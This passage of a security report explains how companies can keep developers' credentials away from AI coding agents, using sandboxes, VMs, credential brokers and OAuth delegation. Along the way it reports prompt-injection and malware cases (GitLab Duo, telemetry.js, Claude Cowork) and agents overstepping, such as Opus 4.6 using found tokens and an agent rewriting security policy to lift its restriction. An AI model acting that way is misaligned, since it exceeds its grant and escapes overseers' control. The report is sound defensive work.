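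The malware could use Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. Each has an option to run without asking the user for approval, meant for people who trust the task and find constant prompts tedious. The malware enabled this option. An approval prompt protects a developer from an agent that she started under settings she chose, but not from another program in her account, which can start the agent with different settings. A company that wants approvals to withstand malware has to enforce them somewhere the developer's account can't change.

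The malware was already running as the developer and could have read the same files without an agent. But the agent could interpret a general request, so the attackers didn't have to predict where each developer kept her secrets. Malware scanners also had less to detect, since the program that read the files was one the developer had installed.

Attackers can also steal secrets by older methods. TFiR reports that in Shai-Hulud, another attack through software packages, 44% of the compromised machines contained ten or more secrets, including GitHub and GitLab tokens. An attacker who reaches such a laptop can take a great deal whether or not an agent is installed. Removing the secrets would therefore help against both kinds of attack, while removing only the agent would not make the laptop safe.

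An attacker who can't run code on the laptop may still be able to manipulate the agent through text it reads. In May 2025, researchers showed this with GitLab Duo, an AI assistant built into GitLab's code-hosting platform. They used prompt injection to alter its code suggestions, extract private source code and leak confidential details of unpatched security flaws, according to the OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The entry reports no criminal use of the flaw. Its summary is AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution.

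This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. The assistant already had access to the private code, so the researchers didn't need to steal a token.

The attack on Nx and the GitLab demonstration therefore need different defences. Checks on software packages might have caught telemetry.js, but they don't cover the wording of a bug report. Defences against prompt injection don't stop malware that starts the agent and writes the request itself. Limiting which outside addresses the agent can contact could help in both cases by making it harder to send the secrets out.

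The causes can also combine. In WIRED's account, a contractor handed over login credentials, the agent sent them to a website, and a flaw in that site could have let an attacker steer the agent. The flaw would have mattered much less if the contractor had not shared the login.

### Which boundary failed

The table lists the cases alongside the three boundaries that protect the example developer's access: her laptop, the multi-factor login and the company network. The last column gives a control that would probably have limited the damage in each case.

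| Cause | Case | What failed | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| User hands over credentials | Accenture contractor (disputed) | The login admitted a program as if it were the contractor, and the network let data out | A separate, limited identity for the agent, and limits on outgoing traffic |
| User hands over credentials | Token for the blocked Confluence pages | The restriction covered one route to the pages, and a personal token opened another | An approved route, and control over who can create tokens |
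| Agent oversteps | Borrowed GitHub and Slack tokens at Anthropic | Nothing separated the agent from other credentials within its reach | Credentials stored where the agent can't read them |
| Agent oversteps | Secrets file read in ten sessions | The laptop let the agent read every secret in the file when it needed one | One narrow token, supplied separately |
| Attacker runs the agent | telemetry.js | The laptop ran hostile code in the developer's account | Isolation of package installs, and fewer stored secrets |
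| Attacker steers the agent with text | GitLab Duo demonstration | None of the three boundaries checks whose instruction the agent is following | Narrower access for the assistant |

The login itself was sound in most of these cases. A stronger second factor would not have stopped Opus 4.6 from using a token it had found, because GitHub requires no second factor when a program presents a valid token. It would not have stopped telemetry.js either, because the agents were already logged in. A hardware key might have made it harder for the contractor to hand over a complete login, but the contractor could have touched the key and then let the agent use the session.

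For the example developer, overstepping may be the most immediate concern, since she hasn't given her agent a password and may never install a compromised package. If the agent's work in its one repository depends on a change in another, her code-hosting token would let it make that change without using anyone else's credential.

### How often this happens

A single case, if accurately reported, shows that a particular path from access to harm exists, but not how often agents take it. Estimating the frequency would require counting the sessions in which an agent could have misused its access as well as those in which it did.

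Anthropic comes closest to measuring how often agents misuse their access. It used another Claude model to monitor about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code during internal testing, and reports finding "occasional incidents" of the kinds its staff had described. It gives no rate, and the monitor may have missed some incidents. To test auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions. It explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The set shows that such actions recur at one company, but their frequency can't be calculated without the number of sessions they came from.

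GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits (saved changes to code) made with Claude Code's help in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of those made by people alone, according to TFiR. Leaking secrets in code is a related problem, but in Anthropic's incidents the agents used secrets that they found. The comparison also doesn't prove that the agent caused the difference. People who use coding agents may work on newer projects or connect to more outside services, and either would give them more secrets to leak.

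The published cases are also a skewed sample, because security vendors have reason to publicize striking examples and affected companies have reason to keep quiet. The Vanguard USA reports that Triner told WIRED that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Some companies may not know they have had a breach, because their logs may record an agent's actions under an employee's name.

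## Keeping the developer's credentials out of the agent's reach

Most of the incidents involved a secret that the agent, or malware using it, could read. If the agent runs somewhere without the developer's secrets, it can't leak them, whatever it does. In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

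All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure isn't a general success rate for such attacks. The instructions came from the user, so defences against malicious third-party text had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

### Five places to run the agent

An agent can run in the developer's own account inside a sandbox, in a separate account on the same laptop, in a container, in a virtual machine or on a remote computer. The table shows what the agent can usually reach in each setup before anyone adds exceptions.

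| Arrangement | Developer's files | Developer's processes | Keychain and browser profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account with an operating-system sandbox | Often all readable, but only the project is writable | Depends on the system | Profile often readable; keychain depends on the system |
| Separate local account | Those whose permissions admit other accounts | Often visible, but not controllable | Neither, if the permissions are right |
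| Container | Only folders shared with it | None | Neither |
| Virtual machine | Only folders shared with it | None | Neither |
| Remote environment | Only files copied there | None | Neither |

An operating-system sandbox disrupts the developer's work the least. Her tools and project stay where they are and commands run at almost full speed, but someone has to work out which files to block. A sandbox suits work that she supervises on a project she trusts. Anthropic considers Claude Code's shell command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs, because other parts of the agent program stay outside it.

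A separate local account for the agent relies on the same file permissions that keep people who share a computer out of each other's files. OpenAI chose this approach for Codex on Windows. Before that, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. The stronger of the two current Windows modes creates local accounts such as CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline and runs commands under them (InfoQ, 2026). Firewall rules can control these accounts' network access.

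How well a separate account protects credentials depends on its permissions. Gadget Hacks describes a GitHub issue about an early version that gave these accounts read access to every user's folder on the computer. That description is second-hand and leaves unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The developer may also have to install tools twice and sort out which account owns which project files. A separate account makes most sense where the agent supports it directly, or where the company can't run containers.

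A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and other processes. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on. Someone has to build an image containing the project's tools, but many companies already do this for automated builds. Every developer can then use the same image. A flaw in the shared kernel can let code escape the container. The program gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the container's kernel requests itself. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports that gVisor can make work that opens and closes many files up to 200 times slower, but hardly slows pure computation.

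A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtualization software to reach the laptop. Virtual machines take extra memory and setup, and they make the agent harder for the company to monitor. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a virtual machine, customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these logs don't replace live monitoring. A virtual machine suits untrusted code and companies whose rules require a separate kernel.

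In a remote environment, the agent works on a computer that never held the developer's keychain or browser profile. Anthropic runs each cloud session in a virtual machine that it shuts down afterward, and the agent can push code only to its current working branch. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes secrets available while the environment installs its software and removes them before the agent starts. Remote environments suit long, unattended tasks, but a vendor's cloud normally can't reach a company's internal hosts. A company can host the environment itself, but it then has to manage isolation and credentials as well.

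The name of Claude Code's Remote Control feature can be misleading. The feature lets a developer direct the agent from a web page, but the agent still runs on her own computer, without a cloud machine or sandbox.

Wherever the agent runs, the files it reads still go to the model's provider.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to limit what each shell command, and every program the command starts, can do. On Windows, the sandbox works only if the developer runs Claude Code inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

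Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox restricts both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access. Commands connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic and checks its destination. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but this measures convenience more than security.

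Anthropic also claims that a compromised agent can't steal SSH keys from inside this sandbox. Sandboxed commands can read the keys by default, so this protection depends on the network limits. A company that wants to block those reads has to configure this itself, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files. An administrator can list files to block and environment variables to remove before each command runs. Another setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading most user files outside the working folders, which is safer than trying to list every secret.

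By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, and some permission settings allow this without asking. Administrators can turn off both behaviours in managed settings, which take priority over the developer's own. To sandbox the file tools and local MCP servers as well, the company has to run the whole agent program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still in beta.

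### The credential broker

An agent with no credentials can't push code or query most internal services. A credential broker is a separate service that holds secrets and makes authenticated requests for the agent without showing it the secrets. Claude Code's cloud version uses one for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. A push works like this:

1. The agent runs the push command. Git has no code-hosting token inside the sandbox, so it sends the request to the broker with a limited credential made for this purpose.
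2. The broker checks that credential, the destination repository and the operation, including whether the push goes to the permitted branch.
3. Outside the sandbox, the broker adds the real token and sends the request to the code-hosting service.
4. The service validates the token and carries out the push. The broker passes the result back to the agent.

Documentation from ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, includes a log of the same exchange with an internal wiki. The agent sends a request without an authorization header, the proxy adds one, and the wiki accepts the request.

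Encryption complicates the third step because most services use HTTPS, and a proxy normally can't read or add to encrypted traffic. One solution is a tool outside the sandbox that accepts the agent's command and makes the request itself. The other is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, adds the secret and encrypts it again, which works with more services but requires the agent's environment to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the company has to block their direct connections or redirect them.

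Claude Code has a local version of the decrypting proxy. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder in place of a secret, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. The administrator should name the hosts for each secret, since otherwise any allowed host to which a command sends the placeholder will receive the secret. On macOS, the substitution works for environment variables but not for credential files, which Claude Code blocks instead.

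A broker prevents the agent from copying the developer's credentials. A stolen token may work from another computer for weeks, while an agent behind a broker loses its access when the company shuts the broker off. Until then, the agent can do anything the broker permits, so a manipulated agent is still Hardy's confused deputy, but with authority over fewer operations. If the broker checks only that a request is going to the code-hosting service, the agent could delete any repository the token allows it to. If the broker also checks the repository and branch, the agent could still push harmful code to that branch.

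The broker should also reject credentials that the agent supplies. Claude Cowork had a flaw that let an attacker use such a credential to steal files. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its approved list. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to the agent's virtual machine.

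### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

OpenAI took a different approach for its own developers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a configuration that sandboxes the agent on the developer's computer and limits what it can do there.

Staff can run Codex in a sandbox mode that only lets it read files or one that also lets it write in approved folders, but they cannot run it without a sandbox. The sample configuration adds `~/development` to the writable folders. This is convenient, but if the example developer kept copies of all 40 repositories there, an agent working on one could change files in the other 39.

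Codex stores its own login and its MCP credentials in the operating system's keychain instead of in a plain file. Developers must log in through ChatGPT, and only to OpenAI's company workspace, so company controls apply to their use of Codex and its activity is available in the company's logs. This rule targets personal accounts like the one the Accenture contractor allegedly used, but it covers only Codex.

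The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample allows Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains, and blocks Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. Commands may also connect to programs on the same computer. Web searches return only pages from OpenAI's stored index.

Command rules let routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and can block dangerous ones or send them for review. The published examples allow staff to view and list pull requests on GitHub, and to inspect resources and logs in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. Read-only commands can still expose secrets. The permitted `kubectl get` command can print passwords stored in Kubernetes if the developer's account can read them, and the sample rule doesn't exclude this. A second agent can review other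 requests to leave the sandbox and approve those that are low-risk.

Administrators distribute these settings through a cloud service, Apple's device management and local files. The samples put the sandbox modes and network policy in the requirements file, whose settings developers can't override, and the writable folders, keyring storage and login rules in an ordinary configuration file. A company that copies the samples should therefore check which settings its staff can change.

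OpenAI gives no figures on how often the controls stopped something harmful. It also doesn't mention a broker for developers' other credentials. The keyring setting protects Codex's login, but not a cloud token that another tool has saved on disk.

### Mistakes that let the credentials back in

Sharing the whole home directory with a container lets every tool find its settings, but it also gives the agent access to cloud tokens, SSH keys and saved Git passwords. Making the directory read-only doesn't protect these credentials, since the agent can still copy what it reads. Project folders can hold passwords too, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs.

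Developers also share sockets with the container, the connection points through which programs on one computer exchange data. With the `ssh-agent` socket, a program in the container can log in to other machines using any key the developer has loaded. By default, `ssh-agent` acts as a broker that checks neither the destination nor the operation. Sharing Docker's control socket is worse, because a program that can use it can start a new container with the laptop's entire disk attached, which defeats the purpose of the first container.

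Passing a command the whole set of environment variables can also expose credentials, on a smaller scale. Codex can start commands with no inherited variables, or filter out those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. That filter would miss a database password stored in `DATABASE_URL`. Listing the few variables a command needs is safer than guessing the names of all the secrets.

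Configuration files in a repository can be dangerous because a stranger may have written them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a repository contained a Claude Code settings file with a hook, a command that runs automatically, and Claude Code ran it at startup before asking about trust. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirmed two Claude Code flaws of this kind in the US government's vulnerability database, including one that could leak the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

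Codex ignores a project's configuration until the user trusts the project. Even then, it ignores project settings that would redirect credentials or change the login provider. The agent can also write such settings for a later session to load, so the company should block the agent from writing to any configuration that an unsandboxed program will load.

### What the research covers

Rashidi's July 2026 review sorts 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026 into 17 categories, including sandboxing, access control, MCP attacks and network limits. Six papers cover access control, six cover escapes and other adversarial tests, and five cover isolation. Only two address identity and credential delegation, which includes how an agent gets limited credentials and how a service can trace a request to a person. One proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for agents. The other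 uses cryptography to tie an agent's capabilities to the context in which someone granted them.

The count probably understates the work on delegation because Rashidi put each paper in a single category and did not search exhaustively. For instance, Rashidi classified Santos-Grueiro's design for permissions that expire at the end of a subtask as access control rather than delegation.

A more important gap for a company choosing among the five arrangements is that none of the isolation or access-control papers compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. This research therefore can't show whether a virtual machine or narrower permissions would prevent more harm, and the company has to choose mainly by what each boundary encloses.

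Marchand and colleagues found that capable models could exploit weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately put into containers. This is a reason to configure containers carefully, but it doesn't show that a well-configured container would fail. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. A company should therefore not rely on a list of forbidden commands to protect a credential that the agent can read.

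Coding agents can also be vulnerable when they aren't running in an unsafe mode. At the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, security researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that excluded attacks requiring such modes.

### The arrangement for the example developer

The example developer's agent may read bug reports from the public and needs access to three internal hosts, so a virtual machine on her laptop suits it. An operating-system sandbox would protect her only if its rules for blocking files were complete, and a vendor's cloud probably couldn't reach the internal hosts. A well-configured container would be a reasonable second choice, especially if her company already maintains one, but a kernel flaw could then expose everything else on the laptop.

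The developer copies one repository into the virtual machine and shares no other folders, sockets or environment variables with it. A broker outside the virtual machine holds her code-hosting token and allows only downloads from that repository and pushes to one branch.

| Access | Agent in her own account | Agent in the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 40 repositories | 1 repository, with pushes to 1 branch |
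| Other files on the laptop | Most of them | None |
| Cloud token | Until 5 p.m. | None |
| Browser session | Until 9 p.m. | None |
| Keys in `ssh-agent` | All loaded keys | None |
| Internal network | 600 hosts | Up to 600 hosts, until the company adds network limits |

The last row may not improve, because a virtual machine's traffic often goes through the laptop's VPN connection. Restricting that traffic to three hosts requires separate network rules. The agent can also read any password ever saved in the repository, including those in old versions of files.

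The developer can undo much of the protection if she collects the agent's code and runs it in her normal account without reviewing it, because any malicious command in it runs with her full access. The broker attaches her token to the agent's pushes, so the code-hosting service still records them under her name.

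## Giving the agent its own identity and a delegated token

Even with the broker in place, the agent's pushes look like the developer's. To tell the two apart, the company has to give the agent its own identity and issue tokens that name both the developer and the agent.

### Impersonation and delegation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, a service can't distinguish the program from the user within the rights that the token covers. With delegation, the program keeps a separate identity, and the token shows that it is acting for a user who has passed some of her rights to it.

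Restricting an impersonation token doesn't turn impersonation into delegation. Even if the token covers only one repository, lasts ten minutes or works only once, it still identifies only the user to the service.

The *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, makes distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation. One reason is that companies detect stolen accounts partly by looking for behaviour unusual for the owner, which is harder when an agent also works under the owner's name. Members of the foundation's working group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants use a partner's own credentials to read email and documents about planned acquisitions. They don't name the firms or say how many there are, so their account shows only that some agents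 do sensitive work under a person's identity.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an earlier white paper for the foundation, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. Under delegation, a service needs proof of the agent program's identity and proof that the user has authenticated and agreed to delegate specific permissions. South considers existing OAuth adequate for an agent that uses a company's internal tools while its user waits. Gaps appear when an agent works across several companies, runs unattended for a long time or serves several people at once.

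### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange combines both proofs in one request. In the example, the broker makes the request, so none of the tokens enters the virtual machine.

1. The developer approves the task at the company's authorization server. The server gives the broker a token that represents her grant, called the subject token.
2. The broker obtains a token that identifies the agent, called the actor token.
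3. The broker authenticates to the authorization server and sends both tokens, along with the name of the service and the permissions the agent needs there.
4. The server validates both tokens, checks whether this agent may act for this developer, and returns a new token.
5. The broker attaches the new token to the agent's push, and the code-hosting service validates it.

The tokens in this example are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a list of named fields, called claims, which the issuer signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Before the exchange, the subject token contains these claims:

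```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-login",
  "sub": "developer",
  "exp": 1793631600,
  "scope": "code:read code:write",
  "may_act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
}
```

After the exchange, the broker holds a second token:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-hosting",
  "sub": "developer",
  "exp": 1793628900,
  "scope": "billing-app:read billing-app:push",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
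}
```

| Claim | Meaning | Change in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, whose signature the recipient checks | None |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token | From the authorization server to the code-hosting service |
| `sub` | The subject, meaning the person whose authority the agent uses | None |
| `exp` | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | From 3 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. (UTC) |
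| `scope` | The permissions | From code in general to one repository |
| `may_act` | Who may act for the subject | Only in the first token |
| `act` | Who is acting for the subject now | Only in the second token |

If the broker sends only the subject token, the result can't be a delegation, because the server has no agent to name. The server may leave the agent out even when it receives both tokens, so the company has to configure it to include the `act` claim. The standard also lets each server decide whether the party requesting an exchange must authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

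The exchange doesn't cancel the subject token, so an agent that could read that token might use it to request more tokens. The subject token should therefore stay with the broker. Servers typically don't issue a refresh token in this kind of exchange, so the broker repeats the exchange every 15 minutes until the subject token expires at 3 p.m. The developer then has to approve more time.

The delegated token helps only if the code-hosting service reads the `act` claim. Software that processes JWTs generally ignores claims it doesn't recognize, so a service that doesn't support `act` might accept the token and record the push under the developer's name alone. The company should test each service for this. Many outside services accept only tokens they issued themselves. For those, the company has to use whatever the service offers for apps that act on a user's behalf.

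MCP connections can also lose the identities of the developer and the agent. South points out that after an agent authenticates to an MCP server, the server must make its own authenticated request to the final tool, such as GitHub. As of October 2025, MCP had not fully standardized this step. If the server uses one shared key for it, GitHub receives neither identity.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for representing the acting party, because existing specifications do so inconsistently across different kinds of token. It separates three identities that services often have to infer from one another. The `client_id` identifies the registered program, `sub` the person who authorized the work, and the `sub` inside `act` whoever is carrying it out. For example, if a company registered its coding agent once for all staff, the `client_id` would show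 which product made a push, but only `act` could identify the copy working for a particular developer.

### Where the agent's own credential comes from

Workload identity lets the agent prove its identity without a permanent secret that someone could copy and use to pose as the agent. A workload is a running program. The company's infrastructure identifies it by checking where and how it runs, then issues it a credential that soon expires.

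Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) as one way to do this for agents, along with SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE's central server first verifies the machine, for instance by checking a statement signed by the cloud provider. A helper program on that machine then examines the program that wants a credential, including the account it runs under and the container image it came from. If these details match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program receives a short-lived certificate or JWT without having to present a stored secret.

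The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is extending this approach to programs that call one another across several systems, such as two companies' clouds.

Verifying which program is asking for a credential is harder on a laptop than on a managed server. On a server, the company controls which software starts and who can log in, and a cloud provider that the developer can't influence confirms the machine's identity. On a laptop, much of the evidence comes from a system that the developer uses all day and may administer. A security chip can prove which laptop it is and that it started with approved software, but not which program is now making the request. If the agent runs in the developer's account, checking the account can't distinguish the agent from her other programs or from malware. Checking the program file may not help either, since the malware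 in the Nx attack used an agent that the developer had installed herself.

NIST adds that agents on local machines make it hard to keep a central register of agent identities, though it expects people to keep using such agents. The OpenID Foundation nevertheless recommends that these agents use workload identity instead of the user's session and receive short-lived tokens for a specific task.

The virtual machine in the example makes this easier. The company can build and sign the virtual machine's image. The helper program can run outside the virtual machine, next to the broker, and identify the virtual machine as a whole. But malware with administrator rights on the laptop might start a different virtual machine and claim the same identity. For sensitive work, a remote environment on the company's own servers provides stronger evidence.

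1Password, which makes a password manager, argues for repeating the check while the agent works and basing the agent's access on the latest result. This could detect that someone has replaced the agent program. It wouldn't detect prompt injection, because the program and the machine stay the same when the model follows an attacker's instruction. 1Password acknowledges this and says any system open to prompt injection should be treated as compromised from the start.

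The company also has to decide how specific an identity should be. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last for a single task. A new identity for each task makes tasks easy to tell apart but leaves administrators with many entries to clean up. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, to create, update and revoke these entries. In the example, the company gives each installed copy of the agent a lasting identity and puts the limits of the task in the token.

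### Letting the identity provider govern other applications

An outside application, such as a hosted wiki, usually has its own authorization server. A developer who wants her agent to use the wiki typically approves the connection there, and her company may never learn of it. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant moves the approval decision to the company's identity provider, which the wiki already trusts for single sign-on.

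1. The developer logs in to the agent application through the identity provider, and the application receives proof that she has authenticated.
2. The application sends this proof to the identity provider in a token exchange and asks for access to the wiki.
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows this application to use the wiki for this developer. If so, it returns a signed JWT addressed to the wiki's authorization server.
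4. The application presents the JWT to that server, which validates it and issues an ordinary access token for the wiki.

An administrator can then allow or block an agent's connections in one place, and the developer doesn't have to approve each application separately. The wiki's server still makes the final decision about what its token permits. The method works only with applications that support it, and it can't prevent workarounds such as the personal API token that gave an assistant access to blocked Confluence pages.

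The standards are at different stages:

| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Issues a token that can name the user and the agent | IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own credential | In use; NIST recommends building on it |
| WIMSE | Extends workload identity across several systems | Emerging, according to NIST in 2026 |
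| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets the identity provider govern access to other applications | Emerging, according to NIST in 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Describes the acting party in a consistent way | An individual's draft; first version April 2026, due to expire on 1 November 2026 |

A company can therefore use established standards to build delegation within its own systems. For standards still in draft, it should ask each vendor which version its product supports.

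Vendors are building their own tools without waiting for the drafts. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's directory. VentureBeat (2026) compared Microsoft's tools with those of Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks at the 2026 RSA Conference, a security trade event. Entra could govern the identities of individual agents but did not track work that one agent passed to another. All four vendors could register agents, but they had no common identity standard. South had warned that such proprietary systems would force companies to build a separate integration for each.

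### Requiring three permissions at once

An action should go ahead only if the user and the agent both have the right to perform it and the task's grant includes it. A token that names both the user and the agent doesn't by itself determine what the agent may do.

Suppose the company's coding agent works for several teams and may open 25 repositories. The developer may open 40, and 15 are open to both. If the code-hosting service checked only the agent's permissions, the developer could use the agent to read ten repositories that are closed to her. Hardy's compiler had the same fault, because it used its own permission to write a file for a user who wasn't allowed to write it. If the service checked only the developer's permissions, a malicious instruction in a bug report could affect all 40 repositories that she may open. If it checked both, the agent could open only the 15 that are open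 to both, and the task's grant would reduce these to one.

Each refused request below passes two of the checks and fails the third.

| Request | Developer's right | Agent's right | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a fix to the billing repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the payroll repository, which she listed in the task by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete the billing repository, after she granted full control of it | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
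| Change a library that the billing code depends on | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The delegated token contains the information for all three checks: the user in `sub`, the agent in `act`, and the task's limits in `aud` and `scope`. RFC 8693 doesn't require a service to combine the checks in this way, so the company has to set the policy. The authorization server can apply the policy when it issues the token. If the service checks again at each request, it catches later changes, such as the developer's removal from a project.

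GitHub already applies the first two checks when an app acts for a user, giving the app only the permissions that both of them have. SC Media published an argument for applying the same rule to agents, based on an incident with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed a two-person review that would have applied if a person had made the change. The rule would have helped only if Kiro's own permissions had excluded unreviewed changes.

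A case that VentureBeat attributes to George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, shows why the lists must be written well. A chief executive's agent lacked permission to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed. If the executive was allowed to change the policy, checking the user's rights would not have stopped the agent. Checking the agent's own rights or the task's grant could have stopped it, but only if one of them excluded security policies. Kurtz did not name the company, so outsiders can't check the details.

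### The dispute over separate identities

NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. In VentureBeat's paraphrase, Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, wants to collapse agent identities back to the person they act for, and thinks an agent should never have more privileges than that person.

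Each side has a good argument. If agents have their own permissions, employees may gain access through an agent that they would never be given directly, as with the ten closed repositories in the example. But if an agent has no identity apart from its user's, the company can't tell the agent's actions from the user's or suspend the agent without also locking the user out. Zaitsev himself told VentureBeat that when an agent runs someone's browser, typical security logs can't show whether the agent or the person acted. CrowdStrike addresses this by recording on the computer itself which program started which.

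The company's position has since moved closer to NIST's. In April, CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2026) recommended mapping each agent to its human creator, with finer identity controls where possible. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a product that gives every agent an identity based on SPIFFE and takes into account who owns the agent and who is calling it. In September, the company announced a product that gives agents no permanent credentials and ties each action to the human or workload behind it. The June and September announcements are sales material, so they are good evidence of what the company now advocates but not of how well the products work.

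A token that names both the agent and the human satisfies most of what NIST and Zaitsev ask for. The agent has its own identifier and credential, as NIST wants, and the human remains the subject, as Zaitsev wants. Zaitsev's limit on privileges holds only if the company enforces the permission rule, because the token format doesn't enforce it.

Delegated tokens don't fit every case. An agent that checks servers every night on its own account has no user to name in `sub`. NIST's wording allows for this, since a system can also operate an agent, but under Zaitsev's approach the company would have to choose a responsible person. That person may not be the agent's creator. If one engineer sets up an agent for 50 colleagues, tracing every action to the engineer would blame the wrong person, whereas `sub` names whoever authorized the task. South finds no widely used protocol for an agent that serves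 a whole team at once, with different permissions for each member. An agent that clicks through websites in the developer's browser sends her session cookie instead of the delegated token.

Delegation is harder still when agents work in a chain. VentureBeat reports that one of 100 agents in a Slack workspace found a defect and another committed the fix, with no human approval. An OAuth token can list every agent that has handled the work, because RFC 8693 lets one `act` claim contain another, so VentureBeat is partly wrong to conclude that OAuth has no means of establishing trust between agents. But services must ignore the earlier agents when they decide on access, so the list helps investigators afterwards but doesn't limit what the last agent can do.

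### The NCCoE project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry, plans to demonstrate how companies can apply these standards to agents. Booth and colleagues wrote their concept paper to prepare for the project, and NIST took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned".

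The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper has "AI". The center has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. The project is supposed to produce a practice guide, with example systems that the center builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

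NIST reports that companies and identity vendors agree on treating agents as distinct entities. Individual commenters also asked for more:

- CrowdStrike wanted the project to cover more than one person using one agent. It asked for plans that include several agents working together, and suggested diagrams for agents that run for long periods, assign themselves work or call other agents.
- 1Password asked NIST to make zero trust a hard requirement for any design it accepts.
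- The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, two industry groups, asked for durable records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Kotz summarizes their comments for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. They also want auditors to be able to review how an agent's identity is tied to a person and what that person delegated.

These commenters are all vendors or industry groups, and both CrowdStrike and 1Password sell access-control products, so their requests may not be representative of the 600 responses.

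The first phase will cover only agents inside an organization and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later. Booth and colleagues propose three possible uses: office work, security operations, and software development and deployment. The software proposal focuses on automated pipelines, which usually run on managed servers, so a guide based on it could leave out the harder problem of vouching for an agent on a developer's laptop.

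## Limiting what a token permits, for how long and from which device

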